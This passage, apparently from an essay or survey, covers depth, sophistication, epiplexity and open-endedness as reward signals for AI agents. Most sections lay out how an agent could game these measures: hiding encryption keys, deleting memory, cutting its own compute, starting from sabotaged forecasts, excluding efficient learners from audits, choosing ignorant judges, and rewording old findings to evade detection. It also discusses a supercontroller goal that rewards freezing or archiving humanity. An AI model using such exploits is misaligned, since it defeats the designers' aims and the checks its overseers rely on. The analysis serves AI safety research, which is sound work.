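A related measure, computational depth, is K^t(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits the shortest program for x needs if it must finish within t steps. Antunes, Matos and colleagues (2008), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, describe depth as a trade-off between running time and excess program length. Logical depth fixes the excess and measures the running time, and computational depth does the reverse.

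The table adds a fourth string to the earlier three. A 5,000-bit program makes it by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input, to its own output for 2⁶⁰ steps and then stretching the result to 2²⁰ bits. The figures assume no shorter programs or shortcuts exist.

| String | Logical depth, in steps | K^t − K, t = 2 million | K^t − K, t = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | About 1 million | 0 | 0 |
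| Coin tosses | About 1 million | About 0 | About 0 |
| Generator's output | 67 million | 1,043,548 | 0 |
| Repeated hash | About 10¹⁸ | 1,043,676 | 1,043,676 |

The generator's output counts as almost as deep as the repeated hash under the shorter time limit, but has no depth under the longer one. Running the hash for another 2⁶⁰ steps would double its logical depth without changing its computational depth, so an agent rewarded for computational depth has no reason to compute for much longer than t.

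For infinite sequences, mathematicians can avoid choosing t. Downey, MacInerney and Ng call a sequence deep if, for every computable time limit t, K^t − K eventually exceeds every constant. They note that Bennett proved that computable sequences and sufficiently random ones are shallow in this sense. A computer that runs forever without outside input therefore never prints a deep sequence, however much computation it does.

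*Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) defines versions of logical depth for observers with a fixed, finite memory and for observers limited to polynomial time. Repetitive and random sequences are still shallow, and a slow growth law still holds. But a computer with exponential time can produce a sequence that is deep for polynomial-time observers, such as a list of which programs halt within an exponential time limit.

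### Depth as a goal

Bennett does not propose depth as a reward for agents, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an agent's reward is the logical depth of whatever it produces, at a fixed significance level. As with K^t, deleting its memory doesn't raise the score. The agent also has a reason to keep good records, since erasing the evidence of past work makes its output shallower.

A goal that rewards logical depth requires the agent to carry out the computation behind an object. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it would start a long computation when given to a computer as input. Such an object can be shallow, because it need not contain evidence that anyone has run the computation. For example, a program that would solve chess brings no reward until the agent runs it.

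Unlike K(x), depth can reward mathematical proofs. A short program can find any proof by searching through all possible proofs, but it is slow. If every faster program has to contain a large part of the proof, the proof is deep.

But a repeated hash is deep too, and it is much easier to produce than a useful proof. The agent can choose a hash function and apply it for as long as its hardware lasts, without looking at the world or understanding anything. More or faster hardware will raise the score. The slow growth law prevents the agent from faking this work, but the work can still be useless.

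The score can even be higher for a less compact form of the same knowledge. Bennett compares two ways of recording which programs eventually halt. A plain list of answers is deep. Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits encode the same answers in exponentially less space, is shallow and looks completely random because extracting the answers from it takes so long.

An agent could also acquire depth that it did not create. Downloading the chess table would earn the agent full credit for the search that produced it, just as the flask gains most of its depth from one bacterium. A designer could measure depth relative to everything that already exists, but would then need a complete record of what exists.

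Nobody can compute depth in general. In principle, a judge can prove that a string is deep by running every program for d steps, finding those that print the string, and showing that each of these can be compressed by s bits, but this takes exponential effort. Proving that a string is shallow requires proving that some fast program is incompressible, which Chaitin's limit rules out for all but fairly short programs.

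If the judge relied on the fastest known program instead, an agent could hide a faster one. For example, it could choose two large secret primes, multiply them to get N, and publish N with the result of squaring 2 about 2⁶⁰ times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. As far as anyone knows, an outsider who can't factor N has to do the squarings one by one. The agent can use the primes to get the answer in a few thousand multiplications. The judge would credit the agent with 2⁶⁰ squarings, but the true depth is low because a program containing the primes is fast and no less plausible than one containing N.

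### Preserving humanity by preserving its depth

The researcher Sebastian Benthall proposed a goal based on depth in a forum post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*. He asked what objective a machine could pursue with unlimited skill without wiping out humanity. He wanted people to survive in tolerable conditions and did not claim that his objective would create a utopia. His answer was to maximise

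g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

u describes the universe at some future time, and h describes humanity when the machine starts, including DNA, brains, culture and perhaps all of recorded history. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has h. The score is therefore how much work having h saves.

Benthall compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life has continued for a few thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make self-replicating machines. A computer that has h can reach the human future quickly by continuing from where h stops, so D(u/h) is low and the score is high. Knowing about humanity helps little in computing the crystal future, so D(u/h) is close to D(u) and the score is near zero.

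Readers of *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* doubted that the machine would choose the human future. One argued that the machine would run h through a hash function many times and fill the universe with the result. Knowing h would make that result much easier to compute, but nothing people care about would survive. Benthall objected that repeating one result would limit the universe's depth, and another reader answered that the machine could keep hashing.

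Another reader suggested putting people in stasis and superheating the Moon. Benthall replied that heat creates entropy, not depth, but he offered a stronger version in which the machine freezes humanity and fills space with an intricate fractal. He estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h).

Substituting this estimate into the formula gives g(u) = D(h), which is roughly the highest score any future can earn. This is an inference from the fact that a computer can always produce u by first computing h and then computing u from h. D(u) is therefore at most about D(h) + D(u/h), so g(u) is at most about D(h). A complete archive of humanity in a vault, with nobody alive, also reaches this maximum, because D(u) is then about D(h) and D(u/h) is close to zero. Under this objective, the machine has no reason to prefer living people to frozen people or an archive, and endlessly hashing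 h can't score higher than any of them.

One reader asked why a designer who could write down h would not just program the machine to preserve it. Benthall answered that it is easier to describe everything that might matter about humanity than to work out what is essential. He also meant his formula to keep human processes going, not just to preserve a description of them, but the archive shows that it doesn't.

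### Predicting the next discovery

Depth measures work already done, but an agent looking for discoveries has to decide what to study before it does the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past compression progress can guide that choice. They use the curve of K^t against the time limit, which they call a complexity–runtime profile. Each drop in the curve is a better explanation available only with more computation. An object is deep if its profile keeps dropping significantly even at very long running times.

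The profile is applied to a new object joined to the agent's compressed history. The curve can therefore drop because the object has a pattern of its own, or because it reveals a pattern in what the agent already knew. An object that is random relative to the history adds only noise.

Suppose the agent has seen the profile up to some point. The main result is that the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last drop, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the stagnation length. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter, yet many practical systems choose tasks by the size of recent progress on them.

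The result measures time using the Busy Beaver function BB(k), which is the longest time that any k-bit program can run before halting. BB(k) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber put a running time of BB(k) steps at position k on the time axis, so moving from 100 to 200 means going from BB(100) steps to BB(200), which no physical computer could do.

The proof works by counting strings. If a profile has its last drop at position m and ends at a description length of k bits, about 2^(k−m) strings share it. Suppose the last drop so far was at 100, the best description has 1,000 bits, and the agent has watched up to position 200. About 2⁹⁰⁰ strings have no further drops, and only about 2⁸⁰¹ have at least one. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, the probability of another drop is about 2⁻⁹⁹. These counts could be off by a factor polynomial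 in the string's length, so the result is of little use when the gap is only a few bits.

Expected progress also depends on where the data come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three prior distributions. The length prior corresponds to typing strings at random. The algorithmic prior corresponds to typing programs at random, which makes strings with short descriptions more likely. The speed prior also penalises long running times. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

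| Prior | Probability of another drop | Average saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2⁻⁹⁹ | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 800 times as high | 400 bits |
| Speed | About 0 | 400 bits |

In this example, expected progress is about 160,000 times as high under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, but negligible under both. The choice of prior matters more when the last drop was recent. The speed prior gives any further drop a probability near zero because, on the Busy Beaver scale, it would take an extremely long time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say this is partly an artefact of the scale.

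Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments with real running times, using three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. The experiments covered about 120 million programs for a 2-tag system, which is a set of string-rewriting rules; about 34 million for Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells; and about 2.3 billion for Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. They then built profiles for outputs that several programs with different running times had produced.

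In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last progress grew, and the algorithmic prior gave the most optimistic forecasts. The speed prior did better than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, which had no very fast programs. The experiments support the pattern outside the Busy Beaver regime, but only for tiny programs, with at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck and 25 bits in Rule 110.

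Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect richer subjects, such as biology or the study of the weather, to behave differently. Each discovery there tends to reveal new puzzles, so a long record of progress may be a better guide than the latest drop alone. They suggest that an agent could learn separate priors for different kinds of data and expect steadier progress on, say, a mathematical proof than on a noisy recording.

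### The encrypted stream on a profile

Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not discuss encryption, so applying their profile to it is an inference. The device encrypts 8,388,608 ones with a 256-bit key. If the generator needs 64 steps per bit, a program that contains the key can print the stream in about 2²⁹ (537 million) steps. At that point the profile drops from more than eight million bits to a few thousand, and it stays almost flat afterward, so the stream is shallow.

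The agent can plot only a curve of the best programs it has found, not the true profile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner's curve will stay close to the true profile. Encryption breaks this assumption, because the two curves can differ by millions of bits as long as the key stays secret. Bennett calls an object like this cryptic, meaning that it is hard to find a near-shortest program for it from the object itself.

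An agent that followed the stagnation rule would soon give up on a single encrypted stream because it would make no progress. When the key appeared, the agent's curve would drop and the stream would seem highly promising, just when no further progress was possible. A device that kept revealing keys would reset the stagnation length each time. The agent would then be right to expect more compression progress from the device, so the rule would help it find Yudkowsky's exploit.

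Rewarding depth instead would make the ordinary encrypted stream nearly worthless, but an agent could build a deep version. It could divide a 10,000-bit file into ten blocks and encrypt each with a key that takes a thousand times as many hash steps to compute as the previous one. As the time limit grew, the keys would become computable one by one, and the true profile would drop by nearly 1,000 bits each time. The depth would be real, because the agent would have to compute every key to build the file, and the steady drops would resemble the profile of a rich scientific subject.

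## Structure that a bounded observer can learn

Logical depth gives a high score to any long computation, even repeated hashing, from which an observer learns nothing. Sophistication, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, divides an object's description into a pattern and the accidental details that the pattern leaves open, and counts only the pattern.

Suppose a million-bit string is random except that exactly 300,000 of its bits are ones. A short program can describe the set of all such strings, and specifying this one takes about 881,000 more bits. Sophistication counts only the program's length, so it is low for this string even though the string's Kolmogorov complexity is high.

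In a version that Finzi and colleagues discuss, a program p turns an input d into the string x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p for which

length of p + length of d ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. The program must also halt on every input. Otherwise p could always be a general interpreter, d could be the shortest program for x, and every string would have the same tiny sophistication.

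Repeating strings have low sophistication because a short p prints them without any input, and so do coin tosses, because p only has to copy d. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that some n-bit strings provably have a sophistication close to n, but clear examples are hard to give. Sophistication can't be much higher than K(x), so Chaitin's limit prevents anyone from proving that a particular string is highly sophisticated. Intricate-looking objects may also have simple explanations. Two liquids form complicated swirls as they mix, but a short program with unlimited time could simulate them from a random starting state. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), researchers do not expect statistical experiments to produce strings that lack a simple pattern of this kind.

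Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to add a time limit, replacing K(x) with K^t(x), makes the measure useless. Let p be an interpreter that runs d for at most t steps and prints 0 if d has not finished. This p always halts and has the same short length for every string, so all the information moves into d.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues start instead from a source X that produces strings with certain probabilities. A whole dataset counts as one long string. A model is a program that can do two things within T steps: generate a string, and calculate the probability P(x) of any string it is given. The best model, P*, minimises

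length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the average surprisal under P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). The interpreter with a timer no longer causes trouble, probably because calculating how likely it is to print x would mean trying a huge number of inputs. (This explanation is an inference.)

Suppose a source starts at a random point in the cycle 00010111 and prints a million bits. The program lengths in the table are illustrative.

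| Model | Program | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits |
| Repeating cycle | 200 bits | 3 bits | 203 bits |

An observer who can use the cycle model finds 200 bits of structure and 3 bits of entropy. The definition also allows limits other than time, such as limits on memory. An observer who predicts only from the last two bits has to use the coin-toss model and finds 100 bits of structure and a million bits of entropy. Losing a bit of memory therefore raises the entropy but lowers the epiplexity, so an agent rewarded for structure has no reason to give up that memory here.

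### Why noise and encryption earn little

Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity because the short coin-toss program is already the best model. Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues extends this to pseudorandom generators. If a generator turns a random seed into n bits, and no efficient observer can tell them from coin tosses with an advantage above ε, then for polynomial time limits

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

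epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. Since ε is negligible, the output has nearly maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity.

To prove the lower bound, let P be any efficient model. P encodes a string in at least t bits fewer than n only if it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings qualify, and coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. An observer can check whether a string qualifies by running P, so the generator's output must qualify with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Otherwise, the check would break the generator. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. A longer model would add more bits than it saves, so the best model is short.

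The generator is a short program that produces strings quickly, and each of its outputs has a low K^t. But it doesn't qualify as a model under this definition, because it can't calculate the probabilities of those strings without searching for seeds.

Yudkowsky's encryption device would also add little epiplexity, though this is an inference. If the device never reveals its keys, Theorem 9 applies. If it reveals them, the best model is a program that uses each key to decode the matching stream. The program is a few thousand bits long no matter how many streams there are, and the random keys count as entropy. A thousand rounds would therefore add a few thousand bits of epiplexity in total, compared with more than eight billion bits of compression progress.

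Theorem 10 shows that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its key. The source prints a random m-bit input followed by the function's answer. A model that stores the key can predict every answer. A program that predicted well for a noticeable share of keys would break the function's security, so each program works for very few keys. There aren't enough short programs to cover every key, so for at least one key the best model is longer than log₂ m bits.

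This guarantees only very slow growth, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The proof also doesn't identify the key. Finzi and colleagues find far more structure in real data, but they have to estimate the amount.

### Measuring structure with neural networks

Nobody can search through all efficient programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Counting the bits needed to store every weight would greatly exaggerate how much a network has learned, so they measure the information needed to reproduce its training.

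The simpler estimate is the area under the training loss curve above its final value. It is calculated by subtracting the finished network's loss from the loss on each new batch before training on it, then adding up the differences. If the losses on four batches are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished network's loss is 2 bits, the area is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Static produces a flat curve and a simple pattern produces one that drops at once, so both have small areas, while the area is large when the loss falls substantially over many batches.

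This estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the difference. It also relies on a symmetry of Kolmogorov complexity that fails under time limits.

The more rigorous estimate uses two networks, a teacher that learns from real data and a student that learns from samples the teacher generates. Someone who has a copy of the student can reconstruct each sample from a message of about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead. The sum of these divergences over training gives the length of a complete set of instructions for reconstructing the trained student, with a known running time. This estimate takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the area under the curve, and is typically several times smaller. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, but this is not guaranteed.

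With either method, the researchers vary the size of the network and the amount of training data to find the shortest total description within the time limit. A network with N parameters takes about 6N calculations per token to train and 2N per token to evaluate.

### Cellular automata, chess and text

One set of experiments used rows of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Finzi and colleagues found three different results for rules of almost the same length:

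| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

The order of the data also matters. Networks with up to 160 million parameters were trained on five billion tokens of chess records, with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but reconstructing a game from its final position is hard. Putting the board first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two orders were about the same. After extra training on 50,000 examples, the board-first networks were about as good at chess puzzles as the moves-first networks and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

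Text had the highest epiplexity of the three kinds of real data they compared, followed by chess and then small pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random. For larger datasets, they derived a formula from published measurements of how loss falls with more data. With unlimited computing power,

epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens, and β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls. Putting in their constants gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text, or 11 gigabytes. This is about 3% of the total information in the text and 18 times the structure in a trillion tokens of 32-by-32 images.

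### Epiplexity as a reward

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used the loss-curve estimate as a training signal. Across five collections of text, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average scores on other tasks, though five points are weak evidence. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose which kinds of text a model trained on. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. For models a tenth of that size, the new method and the earlier one performed almost equally well.

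In a second experiment, one copy of the language model GPT-2 wrote training text for another. The writer's reward was the drop in the learner's loss on all the text written so far. The table compares this reward with others. Perplexity measures how poorly the original GPT-2 predicts a text, and repetition is the share of four-token sequences that repeat.

| Reward for the writer | Perplexity | Repetition |
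|---|---|---|
| Learning on all stored text | 58 | 0.7% |
| Learning on the current batch only | 170 | 0.2% |
| Low perplexity | 6 | 46.8% |
| No reward (writer unchanged) | 63 | 1.6% |
| Real text, for comparison | 25 | 3.4% |

A reward based only on the current batch pushed the writer towards noise, and a reward for low perplexity pushed it towards repetition. The epiplexity reward avoided both, but its benefits were modest. The learner's average score on language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, while text from an unchanged writer raised it to 76.0. The learner also predicted real text less well than one trained on the unchanged writer's output. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise a proxy and have not proved that maximising it maximises true epiplexity.

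Their reward has the same form as Schmidhuber's compression progress, since it also compares an old model with a new one on a growing history. This suggests that the encrypted stream and the cycle of forgetting and relearning would earn reward here too, though GPT-2 is probably too weak to discover such plans.

Strong optimisation may already weaken the link between epiplexity and usefulness. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) estimated the epiplexity of data that various programs generated for training language models. Across all the programs, models trained on data with more epiplexity tended to predict real text better later (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity), while their final loss on the programs' data barely predicted how well they would do. But epiplexity was less reliable for ranking programs from a single search. In two of three searches, data from the program kept after the fifth round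 had more epiplexity than data from the final program, even though the final program led to better prediction.

Researchers also use epiplexity to study self-play, in which a language model sets problems for itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that progress stops unless each round's problems contain more learnable structure than the last. They cite a system that drifted towards trivial problems such as f(x) = x. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator that games its reward.

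### Raising the score by computing less

More computing power never lengthens the shortest total description, but it can change how much of that description is structure. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row of cells 64 steps ahead directly. Others predicted every fourth row up to the 64th, which takes more computation but allows a network to simulate the rule. At low budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with more computation, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a threshold, the step-by-step networks did better and epiplexity fell sharply.

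The table uses made-up numbers to show what this means for an agent.

| Computing budget | Best model | Epiplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Coin tosses | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Medium | Catalogue of moving patterns | 20,000 bits | 400,000 bits |
| High | Simulation of the rule | 500 bits | 0 bits |

If an agent with the high budget were rewarded for epiplexity at its current budget, it could raise its score from 500 to 20,000 bits by cutting its own computing power. This would be self-handicapping in the same sense as deleting a bit of memory. The example is an inference, because Finzi and colleagues do not discuss rewards for agents.

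Chess may work the same way. With an astronomical amount of computation, a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, cannot search that far and relies on a network with tens of millions of parameters.

For most natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure. Under their formula for text, epiplexity at small compute budgets grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.19, so an agent that cut its computing power to a thousandth would lose almost three-quarters of its score. An agent therefore has the most reason to compute less in worlds with simple rules. But an agent that chooses its own data can create such a world, for example by running cellular automata like rule 54 instead of studying anything outside itself. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity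 doesn't seem to have a general limit set by the length of the program that generates the data.

Hiding information can also raise the score. In another experiment, networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a 32-cell row while up to five of the starting cells were hidden. The networks had to work out the hidden cells from the result as they read it, and epiplexity rose with the number hidden. In a similar test, each of eight symbols had its own probabilities for which symbol came next. Epiplexity was higher when Finzi and colleagues hid some of these probabilities than when they hid all or none. An agent could therefore raise its score by covering some of its sensors but not all.

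A designer can prevent these exploits by fixing the time limit and the inputs so that the agent cannot change them. But if the limit is much lower than the agent's own, the agent gets credit for a catalogue of patterns even though it could simulate the rule. If the limit is much higher, the score includes structure that the agent cannot learn. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing a model's capacity as it improves, but an agent that controls the increase can stop just below a threshold like the one for rule 54.

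### Gaming the loss curve

An agent can also manipulate the estimate of epiplexity without changing the true value. The following examples, which are inferences from the method, extend the four-batch calculation above and assume that the network is then used on four more batches with the same final loss.

| Learner | Losses | Area | Total description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 4 bits | 12 bits |
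| Starts worse | 9, 3, 2, 2 | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| Learns more slowly | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6 bits | 14 bits |
| Never learns | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 bits | 20 bits |

If the score is the area under the agent's own curve, the agent can double it by starting with confident wrong forecasts. The same sabotage raises the starting loss on a sealed audit. The teacher-and-student estimate is also vulnerable, because a student that starts further from its teacher produces larger divergences.

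A learner can also score higher by learning slowly. If it needs twice as much data to reach the same loss, D₀ in the formula for text doubles and estimated epiplexity rises by about 22%, even though the text is the same and the learner ends up predicting it less well.

The full procedure guards against this by choosing the learner with the shortest total description. In the table, it picks the ordinary learner and reports 4 bits. But the safeguard works only if someone other than the agent chooses the learners to compare. An agent in charge of the search could leave out the efficient ones.

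Repeated noise is harder to exclude. An agent could toss a coin a million times and put the same results in every training example. A network that memorises them starts with a loss of a million bits per example and ends with almost none, so the estimate of structure includes at least a million bits. Testing the network on new examples from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same results.

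The definition doesn't clearly settle this case. One program can store the block as part of the model, while another can describe it as "a random block, repeated" and encode the million bits as data. Their total lengths are almost equal, so a slightly different programming language could move a million bits from entropy to epiplexity. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Koppel's sophistication may also be unstable, and describes a variant called coarse sophistication that adds the allowance c to the score as a penalty.

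### Counting what the agent already knows

A goal of discovery should not reward an agent repeatedly for the same structure. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity, which measures how much more an observer has to learn when it already has some information, such as a trained model. An agent scored this way would get little reward for a second dataset with the same patterns.

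However, this makes the score depend on the agent's memory again. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model that sees only the simulated prices may have a lot to learn from them, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the conditional epiplexity can collapse. This suggests that an agent that wrote the simulator could restore the score by deleting the code and studying the output as if it were new. As before, preventing this requires a record that the agent can't erase.

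## Letting an outside observer judge what is new

If a goal counts only what is new to an outside observer, the agent has no reason to erase its own memory, but the designer has to choose the observer and keep the agent from exploiting that observer.

### Novel and learnable for a stated observer

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a definition of this kind in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as research papers or strategies for a game. An observer studies the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, on average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

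novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, the system would always go on to produce artifacts that are even harder to predict. Learnability means that each additional artifact the observer studies makes later ones easier to predict.

A television showing static is not novel, because once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely, frames further ahead are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels may be novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help predict new ones. Yudkowsky's encryption device isn't learnable either, because a thousand old keys don't help predict the next encrypted stream.

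The same system can pass for one observer and fail for another.

| System | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs | Mouse | Yes | No |
| Aircraft designs | Engineering student | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft designs | Alien with vast knowledge of flight | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero's Go strategies | Average player | Yes | Only early in training |
| Ever harder Wikipedia articles | Person with limited memory | Yes | Until their memory is full |

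In the last example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow, so reading more no longer guarantees better predictions.

If an agent can affect the observer's memory, a goal that counted only the observer's surprise would reward the agent for making the observer forget. Requiring learnability as well reduces this incentive, though both points are inferences. In the 00010111 world, an observer with two bits of memory gets 1 bit of surprise per step forever. Because this loss never changes, the stream is neither novel nor learnable for that observer.

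Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss function before knowing anything about the system. They also allow a time limit for practical purposes. They estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stayed open-ended for about a month before its new abilities began to level off.

The two conditions don't guarantee that the artifacts are worth having. An agent could meet both by writing an endless encyclopedia of an invented world, with each article building on the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues leave the question of value to the observer's loss function, and they warn that an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

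### How much a Bayesian audience can be surprised

An observer who reasons well limits how much surprise anyone can produce. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) study how a novelist or a sports league should reveal information to entertain an audience. If readers of a mystery give probability μ to the butler being the murderer, their surprise in each chapter is the absolute change in μ.

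The readers use Bayes' rule and know how the author chooses clues, so their belief stays the same on average, like the weights of a knowledge-seeking agent. If they are 90% sure that the butler did it, he must turn out to be guilty 90% of the time.

It follows that if the book reveals the murderer by the end, then

expected sum of squared changes in μ = μ₀(1 − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the readers' belief at the start. This is 0.25 for undecided readers and about 0.05 for readers who start at 5%. Like the limit on information gain, it doesn't depend on how the author spreads the clues. The author can still increase the total surprise by replacing one big change with several smaller ones, since small changes use up less of the budget. The table gives the best plans for readers who start at 50%.

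| Chapters | Best plan | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reveal the murderer | 0.5 |
| 2 | Move belief to 25% or 75%, then reveal | 0.625 |
| 3 | Move belief to 25% or 75%, then either settle the question or return to 50%, then reveal | 0.75 |

With three chapters, half of the books settle the question early and produce a total surprise of 0.5. The other half return to 50% and produce a total of 1. When the number of chapters T is large, the best total is about 0.4√T. A book with a hundred chapters can therefore reach a total of about 4, and a book needs four hundred chapters to reach about 8.

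The author would like to publish only the books that produce a surprise of 1. But readers who knew this would ignore the first two chapters, because the question would always be open again by the third. Only the final revelation would surprise them, for a total of 0.5. Ely and colleagues call this a commitment problem, and note that a sports channel can't make comebacks surprising if it shows only games with comebacks. Rewarding suspense, which they define by how much the next belief could vary, avoids the problem because the best plan produces the same suspense in every book.

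In Dubner's *How to Create Suspense*, Ely describes entertainment as making the best use of "a scarce resource, which is the ability to change someone's beliefs". That ability is scarce only if the audience understands what the author is doing. If a judge took every clue at face value and never learned the author's habits, the author could swing its belief between 10% and 90% in every chapter and score 0.8 per chapter forever. This is an inference, but it is relevant to language models, which don't reliably follow Bayes' rule.

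### Language models as judges of interest

Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer that is part of a system and guides it. Language models are an obvious choice because they are trained on so much human writing. *OMNI* (2023) uses one to model what people find interesting, and so to pick tasks that an agent can learn and that people would find worthwhile. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as computer code. The system then compares each task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting. The archive gives the judge a record of earlier tasks that does not depend on the agent's memory.

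Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this approach will generalise. The judge in effect estimates what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what would most benefit an artificial learner. They also argue that a language model has no special access to what it could itself learn to compress. They think letting many agents judge each other would only "decentralize" the problem.

AutoDiscovery measures changes in a model's beliefs instead of asking for its opinion. To compare the two approaches, Agarwal and colleagues ran the same search with four rewards and had people with advanced science degrees rate the findings.

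| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says it is interested | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says the hypothesis is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Belief change was by far the best way to find results that surprised people, but it did no better at finding results that interested them. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search.

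The details of the belief measure also affect what it rewards. If the model answers "true" k times out of n before seeing the result and k′ times out of n afterwards, the average beliefs are

before: (1 + k)/(2 + n)

after: (1 + k + k′)/(2 + 2n)

The second formula combines both sets of answers. Suppose n is 10. A shift from six "true" answers to three moves the average from 0.58 to 0.45, which crosses the threshold of 0.5 and counts as a surprise. A shift from ten to one moves the average only from 0.92 to 0.55, so it doesn't count, although the model's answers have almost completely reversed. This gives the search an incentive to favour questions on which the model is undecided. The 2026 version compares the average answers directly and would count the larger shift.

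### Choosing an ignorant judge or keeping it ignorant

An agent that could choose its judge would also prefer an undecided one. Under Ely and colleagues' measure, revealing whether a claim is true produces an expected surprise of 0.5 for someone who gave it a 50% chance, but only 0.095 for someone who gave it 5%. If the goal also requires that the judge be able to learn the material, the agent's best choice might be a quick learner who knows almost nothing about the subject.

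The evidence for this incentive is so far only theoretical. In the AutoDiscovery study, the findings surprised people who knew the subject well about as often as people who didn't, so the model wasn't surprised simply because it lacked knowledge. A designer can remove the incentive by naming the judge in advance. The agent might still choose topics the judge knows little about, so the designer may need to fix the range of topics too.

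Nobody intended the judge in the original AutoDiscovery to stay ignorant, but its model never saw the earlier findings, so it overcounted surprises. Showing the model the 25 most similar findings reduced the number of surprises by about 32 out of 85. Showing it all of them worked slightly less well, reducing the number by about 28, and took more than eight times as many tokens in longer runs. A judge with access to a complete record may therefore still fail to use it.

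Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the search chooses hypotheses. Before testing one, the system checks how far the earlier findings move the model's belief about it. The system skips the hypothesis if the belief moves by more than 0.2, because the earlier findings probably already reveal the answer. Among the rest, it prefers those least similar to what it has already tested. An agent could cheat by describing an old finding in unfamiliar terms so that the system fails to retrieve the original. A fixed test set of reworded findings would show how often this works.

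### Tasks that one model sets for another

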